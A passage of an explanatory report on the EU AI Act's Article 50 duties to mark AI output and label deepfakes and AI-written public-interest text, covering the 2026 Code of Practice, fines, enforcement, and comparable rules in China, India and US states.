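| Mark AI output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Provider | Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the input | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
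| Label deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter form of disclosure for evident satire, art or fiction | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The December date comes from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus and applies only to the first duty. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirm that the other duties kept their original date. A political party using an older generator therefore had to start labeling its deepfakes in August, four months before the generator's maker had to start marking them.

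Deepfakes made before 2 August do not need labels. For text, the publication date counts, so an article that AI wrote in July needs a label if a website published it in September without human review.

### What needs a visible label

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the invented 16-year-old who accused Armenia's prime minister in CopyCop's video would count. The definition applies whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no label, and neither does a photograph with corrected colours, but substantial AI changes to the background of a news photograph may require one.

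People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools by the time they first encounter the item. An invisible watermark or a notice in a website's terms of use is not enough.

The deployer of a deepfake must disclose it even in an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, and the ordinary disclosure rule applies to anything that is both creative and informative. This makes it harder to pass off a hoax as a joke afterwards. It also creates a risk for satirists who make deadpan imitations of news bulletins, because they have to judge in advance how obvious the joke will be.

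The rule on text covers subjects such as politics, health and the environment, including local matters. It applies, for example, when a newspaper's website publishes an AI summary of a town council's decision. It does not apply to a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked, because nobody has published it. The rule therefore does not cover most mistakes that AI assistants make about the news, although the assistant's provider must still mark the text.

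### The Code of Practice

On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, on how to meet these duties. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026), the Code states that no single marking technique is currently good enough. Providers that sign it must use at least two where necessary, such as a watermark and data attached to the file. They must also offer tools that let journalists, researchers and others check whether a file is AI-made.

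A second part of the Code covers deployers. They commit to placing an icon or label where people will notice it immediately, normally within the content itself, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). Media companies that sign can use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exception for reviewed text.

Signing the Code makes it easier to prove compliance. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. Following the Code may also reduce a fine.

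By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the providers' part and 219 the deployers' part, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TikTok, ElevenLabs and the makers of Grok and Midjourney are not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to any generator they offer in the EU.

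The deployers that signed include the airline Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, but no well-known political party. Organisations that hide their use of AI have little reason to volunteer, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how the law will affect fabricated news.

### A newspaper, a campaign and an anonymous operator

A newspaper that has a language model draft an article about a hospital closure does not have to label it if an editor has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission adds that readers should be able to find out who that is. A spelling check or a review by another AI system is not enough. If someone has AI rewrite the text after the editor approves it, the exception no longer applies. The exception covers only text, so a deepfake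 illustrating the article would need a label.

The exception spares careful newspapers the loss of trust that AI labels can cause. A content farm does not qualify if it publishes articles about public affairs that nobody has read first, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has. The owner could invent an editor as easily as a reporter, so an authority would have to demand evidence of the review.

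A campaign that makes and posts a deepfake has to label it. If the campaign hires an advertising agency and leaves the decisions about AI to the agency, the agency has to label the deepfake instead. Satire falls under a lighter rule, but the Flemish socialist party's 2018 video of Donald Trump would probably not have qualified, because some viewers thought it was real.

The duty has two large gaps. A supporter who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it. A party that only shares the video does not have to label it either, because neither of them is a deployer. Other laws, such as those on defamation, may still apply. Article 50 also does not prohibit false claims in a labelled deepfake.

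The law also covers an anonymous operator outside the EU who posts a deepfake on the open internet and expects Europeans to see it. An operator who regularly earns money this way, such as someone TikTok pays for false videos of politicians, cannot claim the exemption for personal use. But an authority has to identify the operator before it can impose a fine, and it may have no way to collect the fine from someone in Moscow.

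Marking by providers can help here because a generator can mark its output no matter who uses it. CopyCop apparently avoids such marking by using modified versions of Llama 3. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems, not to models alone, so Meta has no duty under it merely for offering the model. An operator that modifies an AI system and puts it into service under its own name can become a provider, but a covert operation is unlikely to mark its own forgeries.

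The platform that carries a fake is often the easiest company to reach. Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks. The measures it lists include prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, even when they were manipulated without AI.

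### Fines and early evidence

A breach of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while a content farm with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined up to €6,000. The fine alone may not deter a farm that earns more than that by hiding its use of AI.

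Higher figures in some news reports refer to a different rule. A ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent also began on 2 December, and breaking it carries fines of up to 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The EU's Digital Omnibus divides enforcement between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on, with some exceptions, and systems embedded in very large platforms. It can inspect offices, demand documents and impose daily penalties. National authorities supervise most deployers, including newspapers and campaigns.

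Poland's authority began work on 28 October and was the first national AI enforcement body to be fully set up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The authority can order a company to stop using a system, which may deter a content farm more than a €6,000 fine. Common technical standards for marking are still being drafted, according to the same report. Before the rules took effect, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that such gaps could undermine enforcement.

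Some companies have responded to the law. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had explained how it would mark Claude's text. But after the August deadline, Indicator and WITNESS found public detectors from fewer than half of the companies they checked. It is too early to measure any effect on fabricated news, because the marking duty began only in December for older systems, which include many of the most popular generators.

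### China and India

China and India rely more on platforms to label AI content. The table compares their rules with Article 50 and California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as Article 50.

| Law | Makers of generators | People who post | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Add machine-readable marks | Label deepfakes and some text, unless the use is personal | No duty when they only distribute content |
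| China, labelling measures | Add visible labels and hidden data | Declare AI content | Check for hidden data and label posts |
| India, rules for online intermediaries | Add labels and, where feasible, permanent data | Declare AI content on large platforms | Large platforms check declarations and label posts |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Large providers add hidden data and offer a detector | No duty to label | Large platforms must show provenance data from 2027 |

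China's measures have applied since 1 September 2025. If a platform finds hidden data showing that AI made a post, it must label the post as AI-generated. If it finds no such data but the user declares that they used AI, it must label the post as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI-generated content. These three levels are more informative than a single label because they show viewers how strong the evidence is. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels.

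India's rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order. The shorter deadline could limit the spread of a fake, but the three hours start only when the order is made. The Haifa video, for instance, could have gathered most of its views before any official noticed it.

Both countries' rules require platforms to act, so they can limit a fake even when nobody can find its maker. They do not work against fakes on services that ignore the country's law. They also give officials and platforms more influence over what people believe. A mistaken "suspected" label could discredit genuine footage of a protest, and a government could order the removal of an accurate report that embarrasses it. An audit like Indicator's could measure how well platforms in either country comply.

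### American state laws and the courts

The United States has no federal rule on disclaimers for AI-made political advertisements, so campaigns face different rules in each state. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election with the intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. Washington State allows synthetic media of candidates in campaign advertising if it carries a disclosure, and lets candidates sue if it does not.

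These laws have to satisfy the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, including many false statements. When a law restricts political speech because of its content, the state generally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

California lost two cases over its laws on deceptive election content in August 2025. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who made a parody video of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk shared in 2024. The first law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The second law banned distributing certain deceptive election media, and Mendez struck it down under the First Amendment. It allowed parody only with a disclaimer so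 large that it could fill the screen of a video like Kohls's.

By September 2026, federal courts had also struck down deepfake laws in Montana and Hawaii, according to *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026). Mills counts more than 30 differing state frameworks that campaigns still have to follow. A ruling against one state's law does not automatically cancel another's, but opponents can use it to argue against the other law.

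Mendez reasoned that people can answer deceptive political speech with more speech, but corrections often come too late. A ban, however, requires officials and judges to decide during a campaign which criticism of a candidate is too deceptive to publish, and politicians in office have an interest in those decisions. A short, readable disclosure restricts less speech than a ban, so it is more likely to survive in court.

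The 2026 midterms offer little evidence about whether the remaining laws work. Most of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project identified carried no disclaimer, but some states do not require one, so that share does not show how often advertisers broke the law. To test a state's law, researchers would need to compare only the advertisements it covers with similar ones in states without such a law.
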